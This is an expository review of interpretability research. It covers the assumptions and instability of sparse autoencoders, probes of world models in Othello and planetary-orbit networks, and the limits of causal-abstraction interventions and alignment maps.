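The labels on an autoencoder's individual features can fail to reveal the structure those features represent together. Goodfire found a curve in a language model that runs from words that rhyme with "-ore", such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car" to poor ones such as "wire". An autoencoder needed 23 features to reconstruct the curve. Their automatically generated labels include "Words beginning with 'Hor'", words related to absorption, names such as Morris and Morocco, and human evolutionary history. None of the 23 labels mentions rhyme, so someone who read them one at a time might conclude that the model stores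 spellings and a few unrelated topics. However, rhyme is the researchers' interpretation of the curve, and Goodfire's essay describes no intervention to test whether the model uses the curve when it rhymes.

Researchers can sometimes regroup the pieces. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which items are active together or exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. Without labels, the model recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a curve that seemed to track how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues call such regrouping a workaround, because many items respond to several things at once and blur the groups.

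### Treating each word separately

A further assumption comes from adding up the loss one token at a time. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show what this implies by reading the loss as a statement about probability. On this reading, a penalty R on the scores z for one token corresponds to a prior probability proportional to exp(−λR(z)). The penalties for two tokens add up, and

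exp(−λR(z₁) − λR(z₂)) = exp(−λR(z₁)) × exp(−λR(z₂))

The loss corresponds to multiplying probabilities across positions, which is the rule for independent events, so it assumes that the features at one word are unrelated to those at the next. It also assumes that about the same number of features are active at every position.

Sparse autoencoders' assumptions don't match how language models' activations change over a text. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations occupy more dimensions as a text goes on. They could also reconstruct up to 80% of the variance in an activation from the activations for the previous 500 tokens. This makes sense because a text's subject carries over from one sentence to the next, as in a story about Harry Potter.

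The assumption of independence is only a preference, so an autoencoder can keep the same feature active for a whole page if that helps it reconstruct the activations. A fixed limit on active features is stricter. If activations late in a text contain more features than the limit allows, a TopK autoencoder has to omit some or represent nearly identical activations with different features.

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part it can predict from earlier activations and a part that is new. It assumes independence only for the new part. They report that it divides stories into events and correctly handles sentences that mislead readers at first, such as "The old man the boat", while standard autoencoders do badly at both.

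### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

If a sparse autoencoder finds what a network has learned, it should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They then scored the labels of 100 features from each autoencoder. The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to about chance when each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

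That last result suggests an explanation. In a random network, the word "papers" still starts from the same vector each time, and random layers can preserve much of that regularity. An autoencoder can then find an item for "papers", which is easy to label correctly. Many of the random networks' items responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, items in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and one was active on phrases about economic development. A good label is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a feature, but an item that responds to one idea expressed in many different words is better evidence.

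Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could move only about 37 degrees from its starting point. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random. The table compares these restricted autoencoders with fully trained ones.

| | Fully trained | Partly random |
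|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few items | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted versions still learned something, since training could adjust the rest of each autoencoder. But if largely random directions do almost as well, a high score on these tests can't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

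### Different seeds, different features

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed. They counted an item as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both within about 46 degrees of those of its closest partner in the other autoencoder. That is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Only 42% of items were shared on Pythia 160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B. On Pythia, about 35% of the items in one autoencoder appeared in none of eight others.

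Some of the unshared items had good labels. One run had an item for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that item's label scored 0.865 out of 1. The matching item in the other run responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. The label accurately describes when the first item is active, but a researcher who had used the other seed would not have found that item.

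The amount of agreement between runs depends on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports that a penalty on large weights raised the proportion of shared features from 1.9% to 22.5% in autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits. The data had not changed, so the extra agreement came from the penalty, which means that runs can agree because they share a bias.

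Two runs can disagree without either being wrong, just as two surveyors can describe the same field, one by distances north and east and the other by distances along two diagonals. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, when they trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. By a more lenient test that compared only decoder directions, an item reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. The unstable items rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Bhalla and colleagues expect this for curves, because different runs may cut a ring at different places.

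Gerasimov and colleagues also switched off some of the stable items, and then four times as many unstable ones, to make up for how rarely those are active. Losing the stable items did much more damage to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable items more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

### Evidence that depends less on the assumptions

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can accept most of this and still argue that some results don't depend on the choice of dictionary. *SALVE* (2025) describes ten autoencoders that learned different dictionaries for the same classification network. Suppressing each dictionary's main item for a class lowered the network's accuracy along nearly identical curves, and the same classes were hardest to suppress each time. *PhysSAE* (2026) similarly found that dictionaries from different seeds had little in common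 for networks that solve physics equations. By its measure, though, causal effects were about equally localised across separately trained networks.

These results support claims about what a region of activation space does more than claims about which items it consists of. Korznikov and colleagues' largely random dictionaries were as good as trained ones for making precise changes to a model's output. If an edit works, the part of the activation it changed matters to the output, but the network may not treat that part as a unit. Comparing the edit with one from a partly random dictionary would show how much the learned directions added.

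Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when their assumptions differ. The ring of months appears in groups of dictionary items, in the output of a linear probe and in the mathematics of word counts. A bias towards short descriptions can't explain all of these. If two TopK autoencoders both split a concept into eight parts, the reason may only be that both had the same limit on how many items could be active at once.

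### Is it circular to fit the method to the structure?

Hindupur and colleagues recommend designing autoencoders to suit the geometry of the network, but researchers use autoencoders to discover that geometry. To show that concepts can be curved or need several dimensions, Hindupur and colleagues cite, among other evidence, the rings of days and months that Engels and colleagues found with an autoencoder, so results from one design helped to justify the next.

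This matters little for the ring of months, because Karkada and colleagues derived it without an autoencoder. The curve for scientific uncertainty is less secure, because it comes from regrouping an autoencoder's features and nobody predicted it by other means.

Astronomers faced a similar problem when they tested Euclidean geometry with telescopes that relied on it, but they could calculate how much the assumption affected their result. Interpretability researchers can often measure the effect by applying a method where its assumption is false. For example, historical years lie on an open curve. If a method designed to find rings also found one in the years, or in an untrained network, then the ring it found in the months would be no evidence about the calendar. If it found an open curve for the years and a ring for the months, the difference must come from the activations, even though the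 researchers were looking for rings.

No one has yet tested SpaDE this hard. In Hindupur and colleagues' artificial experiments, the clusters were separated by distance, as SpaDE assumes, while some of them broke the other designs' assumptions. Their experiment on DINOv2, an image network, is more informative because they didn't choose how that network arranges its activations. SpaDE's best items matched the ten classes of picture more closely than the other designs' best items did, and they matched a few classes perfectly, including French horns and petrol pumps. But people chose those classes in advance, so the experiment shows that SpaDE is good at finding categories people already use. It doesn't show whether the network divides pictures the same way.

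## Game boards and planetary orbits as tests for a model of the domain

A board game is easier to study because the rules determine what is on every square after every move, whereas nobody can say for certain how a network ought to divide up photographs. A researcher can train a network on records of games without showing it the board, then check whether its activations contain the board state.

### A network that saw only lists of moves

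Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in one game.

The researchers wrote each game as a list of squares, with one token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill. They generated 20 million random legal games and trained a small transformer to predict the next move. It received no rules, no picture of the board, and no information about which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check that it had not simply memorised games, they trained another copy without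 games that began on C5, one of the four possible opening squares. Its error rate was only 0.02% on games it could not have seen.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% or so for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

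They also tested whether the network used this representation. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, let the network finish its calculation, and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per board on average, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The network can't have learned the legal moves for those boards from games that reached them.

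### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than by colour. Linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", but never more than 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

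The reason is the same as in the earlier two-bit example. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd move or "theirs" on an even one. No linear probe can compute this combination of ownership and turn. A probe with a hidden layer can, so Li and colleagues' better probes were computing the colour themselves, which made the network's simple format look complicated.

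Even the 75% has a simple explanation. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that detected exactly which squares were empty and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about three-quarters of the time.

The first linear probes failed because the researchers labelled the pieces black or white, while the network records them as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move. Both sets of labels describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a network that uses "mine" and "theirs" needs only one procedure for finding legal moves, while one that uses black and white would need two. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that drew only on the current player's moves or only on the opponent's, which supports the "mine" and "theirs"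 labels without relying on a probe.

They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and give an example from physics. A neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects looks like a nonlinear representation of distance. But squared distance may be the more natural quantity for the network to record, because Newton's law of gravitation uses it. Whether a representation counts as linear therefore depends partly on which quantity the researcher decided to look for.

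Trying many sets of labels will sometimes turn up one that works by luck, so Nanda and colleagues needed more evidence than a high score. They added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations and checked the network's moves. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without the change. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73. Adding one vector worked about as well as Li and colleagues' gradual adjustment.

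The represented board does not explain everything the network does. From about the thirtieth move, the network increasingly often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could recover the whole board. It may be able to use shortcuts when few squares are empty and most of them are legal. But changing the represented board still changed its moves correctly this late in the game, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

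Later work suggests that the result isn't limited to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Mistral and Llama-2, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks trained on games with altered rules, or on several versions of Othello at once. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked for every version, though less well in the networks trained on a mixture.

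### What counts as a world model

Two of the researchers behind the first Othello study later joined Fernanda Viégas, another of its authors, to define the term they had been using. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), the central condition is

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The state of the world is w, and α turns it into the network's input. The network's early layers, f₁, turn that input into activations, which a probe, g, reads. φ gives a simplified description of the world. In Othello, w is the game in progress, α keeps only the list of moves, and φ labels each square "mine", "theirs" or "empty". The equation holds if the probe gives the same labels as φ. In practice, it only has to hold approximately.

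The equation is too easy to satisfy if g can be any function, because g could then compute the board from the moves by itself. The definition therefore requires both g and φ to be simple, for example by making g linear. A lookup table that played tic-tac-toe perfectly would not automatically qualify, since the definition concerns a system's internals rather than its performance.

To exclude the remaining trivial cases, a world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function can extract it from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that word counts already contain rough geography, so the maps that probes find in language models may not meet this condition. Their other example comes from Floris Takens, who proved that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct a system's n-dimensional state. A network that receives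 such a series may appear to have discovered the whole system when it has only preserved its input.

A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function can find it in the output either. A network trained to judge whether reviews are favourable has to contain that information, so finding it there is unsurprising. A world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, which researchers usually test by intervention. It can also be *local*, meaning that it works only for some inputs, which is all the researchers expect of general-purpose language models.

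In the Othello network, finding which squares are occupied with a linear probe doesn't show a learned world model, because occupancy is already a weighted sum of the moves. Ownership is not such a sum, because later moves can flip a disc back and forth. The legal moves don't determine the whole board either, since different boards can allow the same moves. Together with the interventions, these facts make the Othello board a good example of what the definition was meant to include. The definition doesn't cover how the network would use the board to learn something else.

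### What a network assumes when it learns something new

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested directly whether a network has a model of its domain. They reasoned that a network with such a model should rely on it when it has only a few examples of a new task, so their test measures a learned bias.

In Othello, different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled sequences of moves, and recorded how it labelled other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network generalises by board, two sequences that reach the same board should always get the same label, and sequences that reach different boards should often get different ones. The table scores the network on both predictions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

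| | Same board, same label | Different boards, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Recurrent network, untrained | 0.228 | 0.990 |
| Recurrent network, trained on Othello | 0.632 | 0.797 |

Training on Othello made the recurrent network much better at treating identical boards alike. The transformer showed no such improvement and became worse at telling different boards apart, although its top predictions in ordinary play were legal 99.9% of the time.

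Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. For two different boards with the same legal moves, the transformer's second score was 0.458, compared with 0.625 when the legal moves differed. The other four kinds of network showed the same pattern. This makes sense because they were originally trained to predict moves, and two boards with the same legal moves are interchangeable for predicting the next one.

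This test depends only on whether two sequences reach the same state, so it does not matter whether the researcher calls discs black and white or mine and theirs. She still has to decide what the states are. The result also depends on the amount of further training. The transformer scored 0.862 and 0.363 with 10 labelled examples, and 0.578 and 0.853 with 500.

Random labels are also a harsh test of whether a network represents the board. A network whose activations record each square separately should easily learn a label that depends on who holds a corner. It will learn unrelated labels for two boards that differ by one disc much less easily, and will tend to give both boards the same label. This lowers the second score even if the network represents both boards perfectly.

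The same paper's results on more natural tasks support this objection. Training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% when the new task was to say which colour had more discs, and from 85.5% to 96.5% when it was to say whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board. Something the transformer had learned about the board clearly carried over to the new tasks. Vafa and colleagues emphasise that networks with better scores on the random labels also tended to do better on these tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97.

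### The wrong law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment tested whether a network trained to predict planetary orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravity. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies, proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

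A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, with each coordinate divided into 7,000 bins. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. After further training to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1% of the true values, it predicted the rest poorly.

Next, they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, such as

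F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

and

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

When they repeated the procedure with a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law all five times.

The experiment shows only that the predictions did not follow an inverse-square law. These formulas are not theories that the network holds. The first one ignores distance and can only take values between 0.54 and 1, which means that the search found little to fit.

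The comparison was also somewhat unequal, because the simple predictor received each planet's mass directly. The network could not infer it from positions, since a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network two true forces from every test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from their orbits. That network still produced a wrong law, so the missing masses don't explain the whole failure.

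### Kepler inside the network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the bins. Each bin starts with a random vector, so before training, the vectors for neighbouring positions are no more alike than those for distant ones. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe recovered a bin's coordinate with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as fuzzy clouds. The resulting errors in distance make forces hard to calculate.

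Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on simpler orbits using continuous coordinates. They added noise to the positions in training so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. They call the 100-position networks Keplerian and the two-position networks Newtonian. The Keplerian networks made better predictions.

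The Newtonian result is less surprising than it sounds, because three successive positions are enough to estimate the force. For example, a planet might follow a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration towards the sun is also 1. Its horizontal coordinate at time intervals of 0.2 might be 0.980, 1 and 0.980. Adding the first and last, subtracting twice the middle one and dividing by 0.2² gives an acceleration of about −1, which is correct. So if a network predicts the next position accurately and its activations still contain the last two positions, a linear probe can recover the force almost automatically. Such a force would barely count as emergent under the 2025 definition, since a weighted sum of the input and output already gives it.

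The study is still valuable because it shows that a fixed bias, the number of positions a network can use, affects which description of the same orbits its activations contain. It relies on probes, while Vafa and colleagues tested how a network learns, so it doesn't overturn their result. Liu and colleagues also found that fixing the coordinates was not enough to make the force precisely decodable.

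Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and added physics to the training. In one version, the network also had to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant as the planet orbits. This improved its forecasts of positions, even though it did not use the angular-momentum predictions when forecasting. But the researchers warn that better readouts of physical quantities don't always bring better long forecasts. In separate experiments with pendulum videos, they had a network forecast with learned equations of motion instead of repeatedly predicting image features. Its typical error over 400 steps fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians.

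### Robots on a grid and simulated video games

The Othello and orbit experiments leave open how much of a probe's success comes from what the probe itself learned rather than from the network. To measure this, Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, trained a language model on a million short programs that steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid. Each example gave the starting grid, the final grid and the six to ten actions between them, but not the intermediate grids. They then trained probes to find, after each action, the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock.

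As a control, they changed what the actions meant, so that "turn right" might make the robot turn left. They worked out where the robot would have been under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict those positions from the same activations. The altered task is equally hard for a probe, but the language model had learned only the original meanings. If probes predict the original positions more accurately, the difference must come from the language model.

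| Robot's state after | Probe's accuracy | Advantage over altered meanings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 actions, which appeared in training as final grids | about 48% | about 12 points |
| Fewer or more actions, which never appeared | about 52% | about 4 points |

These figures are for probes with one hidden layer. The language model contributed less where accuracy was higher, so accuracy alone would have been misleading. The advantage was positive for every kind of probe, including when the researchers trained the probe on the states in the first row and tested it on those in the second. The language model had learned something about the hidden grids, but most of the probe's score did not depend on what the model had learned.

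Zhang's *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* studied two networks that simulate the video games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered the score and the positions of objects, and nonlinear probes did only slightly better. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the simulated game correspondingly, which is good evidence that the networks use these quantities. But the ball is visible on the screen in both games, and a weighted sum of pixels can give the position of a bright ball on a dark background. Showing that the position is a learned world model in the 2025 sense would require comparing these probes with probes of the screen itself.

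### When decoding and generalisation disagree

The Othello results conflict less than they appear to. The board and the set of legal moves can both be present in a network's activations, and further training can build on either. A probe trained to find the board will find it even if the network would ignore it when learning something new. Vafa and colleagues' scores are therefore consistent with the evidence that the network represents the board and uses it to choose moves, but they are a reason not to assume that it will use the board for every other purpose.

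Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, mark this difference by calling the ability to do a range of tasks "instrumental knowledge" and reserving "worldly knowledge" for answers that draw on a model of how things are. A network that sorts boards by their legal moves has what it needs for its task but only part of what a player knows. They also doubt that Othello is a good guide to ordinary language. The network trained on millions of games from a tiny domain, and every square had its own token. Few things people write about are sampled so densely or divided so neatly.

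In the opposite conflict, a network generalises well but a probe fails, and the researcher should usually try another format or other labels. For example, linear probes for black and white failed on a network that played legally in games it had never seen, because of the choice of labels.

Agreement between the two kinds of test is stronger evidence, but they can agree because the researcher made the same choice in both. In Vafa and colleagues' orbit network, the map of positions was poor and so were the forces it learned to predict, so the network is unlikely to have had Newton's model. It could still have had a rough version of Kepler's. A researcher could check by repeating their test with tasks that depend on the shape of the orbit instead of the force. If one of Liu and colleagues' long-context networks learned those tasks from a few examples but struggled with forces, it would have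 a model of planetary motion, though not the one Vafa and colleagues were looking for.

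## What interventions on a representation can prove

Probes can detect information that a network doesn't use, so researchers also test probe results with interventions. Causal abstraction extends these tests from single variables to whole algorithms.

### Swapping a value between two runs

Geiger and colleagues explain what it takes for a network to follow an algorithm using a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The task is to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. For example, the answer is yes for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown, but no for two diamonds and a smile with a frown. One natural algorithm stores whether the first pair matches as B₁ and whether the second pair matches as B₂, then answers yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

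To test whether a network does this, researchers run it on two inputs. For example, the base input might be two diamonds and two smiling faces, and the source input might be a diamond, a square and two smiling faces. Copying B₁ from the source to the base changes the algorithm's answer from yes to no, because the first pair now counts as different. The researchers then make the corresponding change in the network and check whether its answer also changes to no.

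They first have to find where the network stores B₁, which is seldom in a single neuron. Suppose one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b. Copying either neuron from another run would alter both a and b. But half the sum of the two neurons is a, and half their difference is b, so in these new coordinates we can copy a by itself. An alignment map, φ, is a change of coordinates like this one. It has to be reversible so that researchers can make the swap in the new coordinates and then translate back:

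h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the coordinates for B₁ taken from φ(h_source))

The network then continues its calculation from h′. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of test cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

Nobody knows the right φ in advance, so researchers usually train it. They leave the network unchanged and adjust φ until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts, then calculate the score on new cases. In a small network trained on the two-pairs task, groups of neurons did not match the algorithm's variables, but groups of coordinates did after a rotation.

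Many researchers hoped this method would overcome the main weakness of probes. A swap can succeed only if changing the activation changes the output, so a high score seems to show that the network uses the variable, which Harding's conditions for representation require.

### Decoded values that did not reach the answer

Interventions are good at refuting explanations that rest on probes alone. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. In base 16, for example, 300 is 1 × 256 + 2 × 16 + 12, so its digits are 1, 2 and 12. The network receives the number N, the base B and the position D, counted from zero on the right, and has to print

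⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 300, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 18.75, which rounds down to 18. Dividing 18 by 16 leaves a remainder of 2.

The transformers got 99.83% of answers right on combinations of number and base that they had not seen. At the token for D, linear probes recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with 0.96, both before and after rounding. A linear formula that predicted these values directly from N, B and D reached only 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for the quotient. But probes could already recover some of these values fairly well before training, which is one reason to be cautious about concluding that the networks calculate the power, then the quotient, then the digit.

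The networks produce their answers at later positions, which use attention to collect information from the token for D. Darade and Thorat replaced everything that these output positions read from that token with what they would have read in a different prompt. If the output positions relied on the quotient stored there, a replacement from a prompt with N = 500 should change the answer in the example from 2 to 15, because 500/16 rounds down to 31. But when the other prompt differed only in N or only in B, the networks kept their original answer every time. When it differed only in D, they switched to the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions were getting D from that token, not the quotient that the probes had found.

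A further search suggested that N, B and D reach the output positions by mostly separate routes and combine there. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the three combine, so the networks may still calculate something like the quotient at that stage. The researchers suggest that the decodable quotient at the earlier token could be a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so processing that is useful at the output positions may also happen where nothing uses the result.

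### Newman's objection and Putnam's rock

Darade and Thorat replaced everything that passed along one route, so they didn't need to train an alignment map. Claims that a network *does* follow an algorithm usually depend on such a map. Philosophers had found long before that we may learn almost nothing from such claims if we can choose any map we like.

In 1927, Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. We know the pattern of relations among its events, but not what those relations are. Max Newman replied in 1928 that this amounts to very little. Suppose someone says that a cup, a stone and a shoe stand in some relation with the same structure as "earlier than" has among Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. We can make this true by listing three pairs, cup and stone, stone and shoe, and cup and shoe, and calling the list a relation. We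 could do the same with any three things, so the claim tells us only how many things there are. Russell conceded the point in a letter. To say something informative, he would have had to specify the relation, for example by saying that the cup, the stone and the shoe are in order of weight, which might be false.

In 1988, Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation. Suppose an abstract machine alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can use "A" for its states at 12:00 and 12:02, and "B" for its states at 12:01 and 12:03. Under this mapping, the rock runs the machine's program. John Searle argued that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movement must match the structure of the word processor WordStar.

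David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also match what the program would do in hypothetical cases. Putnam's mapping doesn't specify what the rock would have done if it had started in state B. Chalmers also required separate parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. Interchange interventions test hypothetical cases directly, so causal abstraction might seem safe from arguments like Putnam's.

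### Any algorithm in any network

It isn't safe if the alignment map can be anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that for any algorithm and any network, some alignment map gives a perfect match, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
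- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with one to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answers to the task.

None of these assumptions is very demanding for a language model that can do the task, although the third can fail for models with large vocabularies. Pimentel and colleagues used the second to show that an untrained network's activations contain as much information as a trained one's.

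The proof constructs the map by giving every activation that can occur at a layer a code in which any one coordinate identifies the input. After a swap, the coordinate for B₁ identifies the source input and the others identify the base input, so together they determine what the algorithm would output. This mixed code never occurs in an ordinary run, so the proof can pair it with any unused activation, and it uses one that makes the network produce that output.

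The map is therefore a lookup table from pairs of inputs to answers. In the two-pairs task, one entry would be for taking B₁ from the run with a diamond and a square and putting it into the run with two diamonds, and its answer would be "no". The table would work even if the network had memorised its answers and never compared two objects.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. For a small network trained on a version of the two-pairs task, linear maps matched the two-step algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. The drop looked like evidence about where the network stored the two comparisons, but nonlinear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer. On networks with random weights, the most complex maps still scored over 80%.

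They then tried language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the pattern ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned this task. But nonlinear maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size.

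A model that can't do a task can still get a perfect score for following an algorithm for it, because the score measures what happens after swaps. When nothing is swapped, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out and the model gives its usual answer, however bad. After a swap, the map determines which activation the model continues from, so a complex enough map can produce one that leads to the right name.

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in a nonlinear format, but if they allow any map, every algorithm passes. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between, and they note that the debate about large and small probes never settled the same question. Linear maps seemed more informative in their experiments. On the largest model, the linear maps' score roughly followed the model's progress at the task during training. But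 the score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task itself.

### Prediction as a further test

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. In their account, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. They count even the most permissive cases as implementation, since any successful map gives a researcher a way to control the network's output. But they deny that every implementation explains what the network does. A good explanation should also predict how the network will respond to untested inputs and behave after further training.

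They illustrate this with a second system for the two-pairs task. It compares the first pair, but calculates the final answer from all four objects in one step, without comparing the second pair separately. From that answer and the first comparison, we can still work out whether the second pair matches. For example, if the answer is yes and the first pair matches, the second pair must match too. A map can therefore translate this system into the two-step algorithm, but the swaps become complicated. To set B₁ to "different", we have to change a stored value and also replace the one-step calculation with one that uses only the second pair.

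The difference between the two systems matters when the objects change. A child who compares each pair separately can do the task with arrows instead of faces as soon as she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, but we have no reason to expect the same of the one-step system.

A smaller example shows how a change of coordinates can complicate a swap. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider two stored bits and replace the first with 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. To set the original first bit to 0, we now have to copy the second bit into the first place, so the value we write depends on the current state. They prove that if each of an algorithm's variables has its own block of coordinates, the only changes that are always harmless are those that recode each block separately and then, optionally, rearrange the coordinates.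 This helps researchers who have already found the right blocks, but it doesn't show them how to find those blocks.

Geiger and colleagues also say that the maps in the theorem were strikingly hard to learn, which would make the theorem less of a practical worry. But Sutter and colleagues found this for only one of the algorithms they tried, which copies the first object and then calculates the answer in one step. Its scores stayed near 50%, but nonlinear maps for the two-step algorithm were easy to learn.

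The appeal to new inputs has better support. Sutter and colleagues' maps scored low on sentences with names that had not appeared in the maps' training data. A map that captured how a model distinguishes ABAB from ABBA should have worked with any names.

Even so, success on new inputs is not enough to show that the model can do the task. The map in the theorem covers every possible input, including names no one has tried, and a better training method might find something close to it. An untrained model's activations still identify the whole sentence, so a capable enough map could learn to recognise the pattern by itself. It would then work with new names because of what the map had learned, even though the model could not do the task.

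Predictions about the answers a model gives without intervention avoid this problem, because no map can affect those answers. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues on variations of familiar tasks, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in Turkish lira instead of dollars. Huang and colleagues used only linear maps to check whether a model processed a new input with an algorithm it already used, which helped them predict whether the model would answer correctly. A map that only computed the correct answers could not have predicted the model's mistakes.

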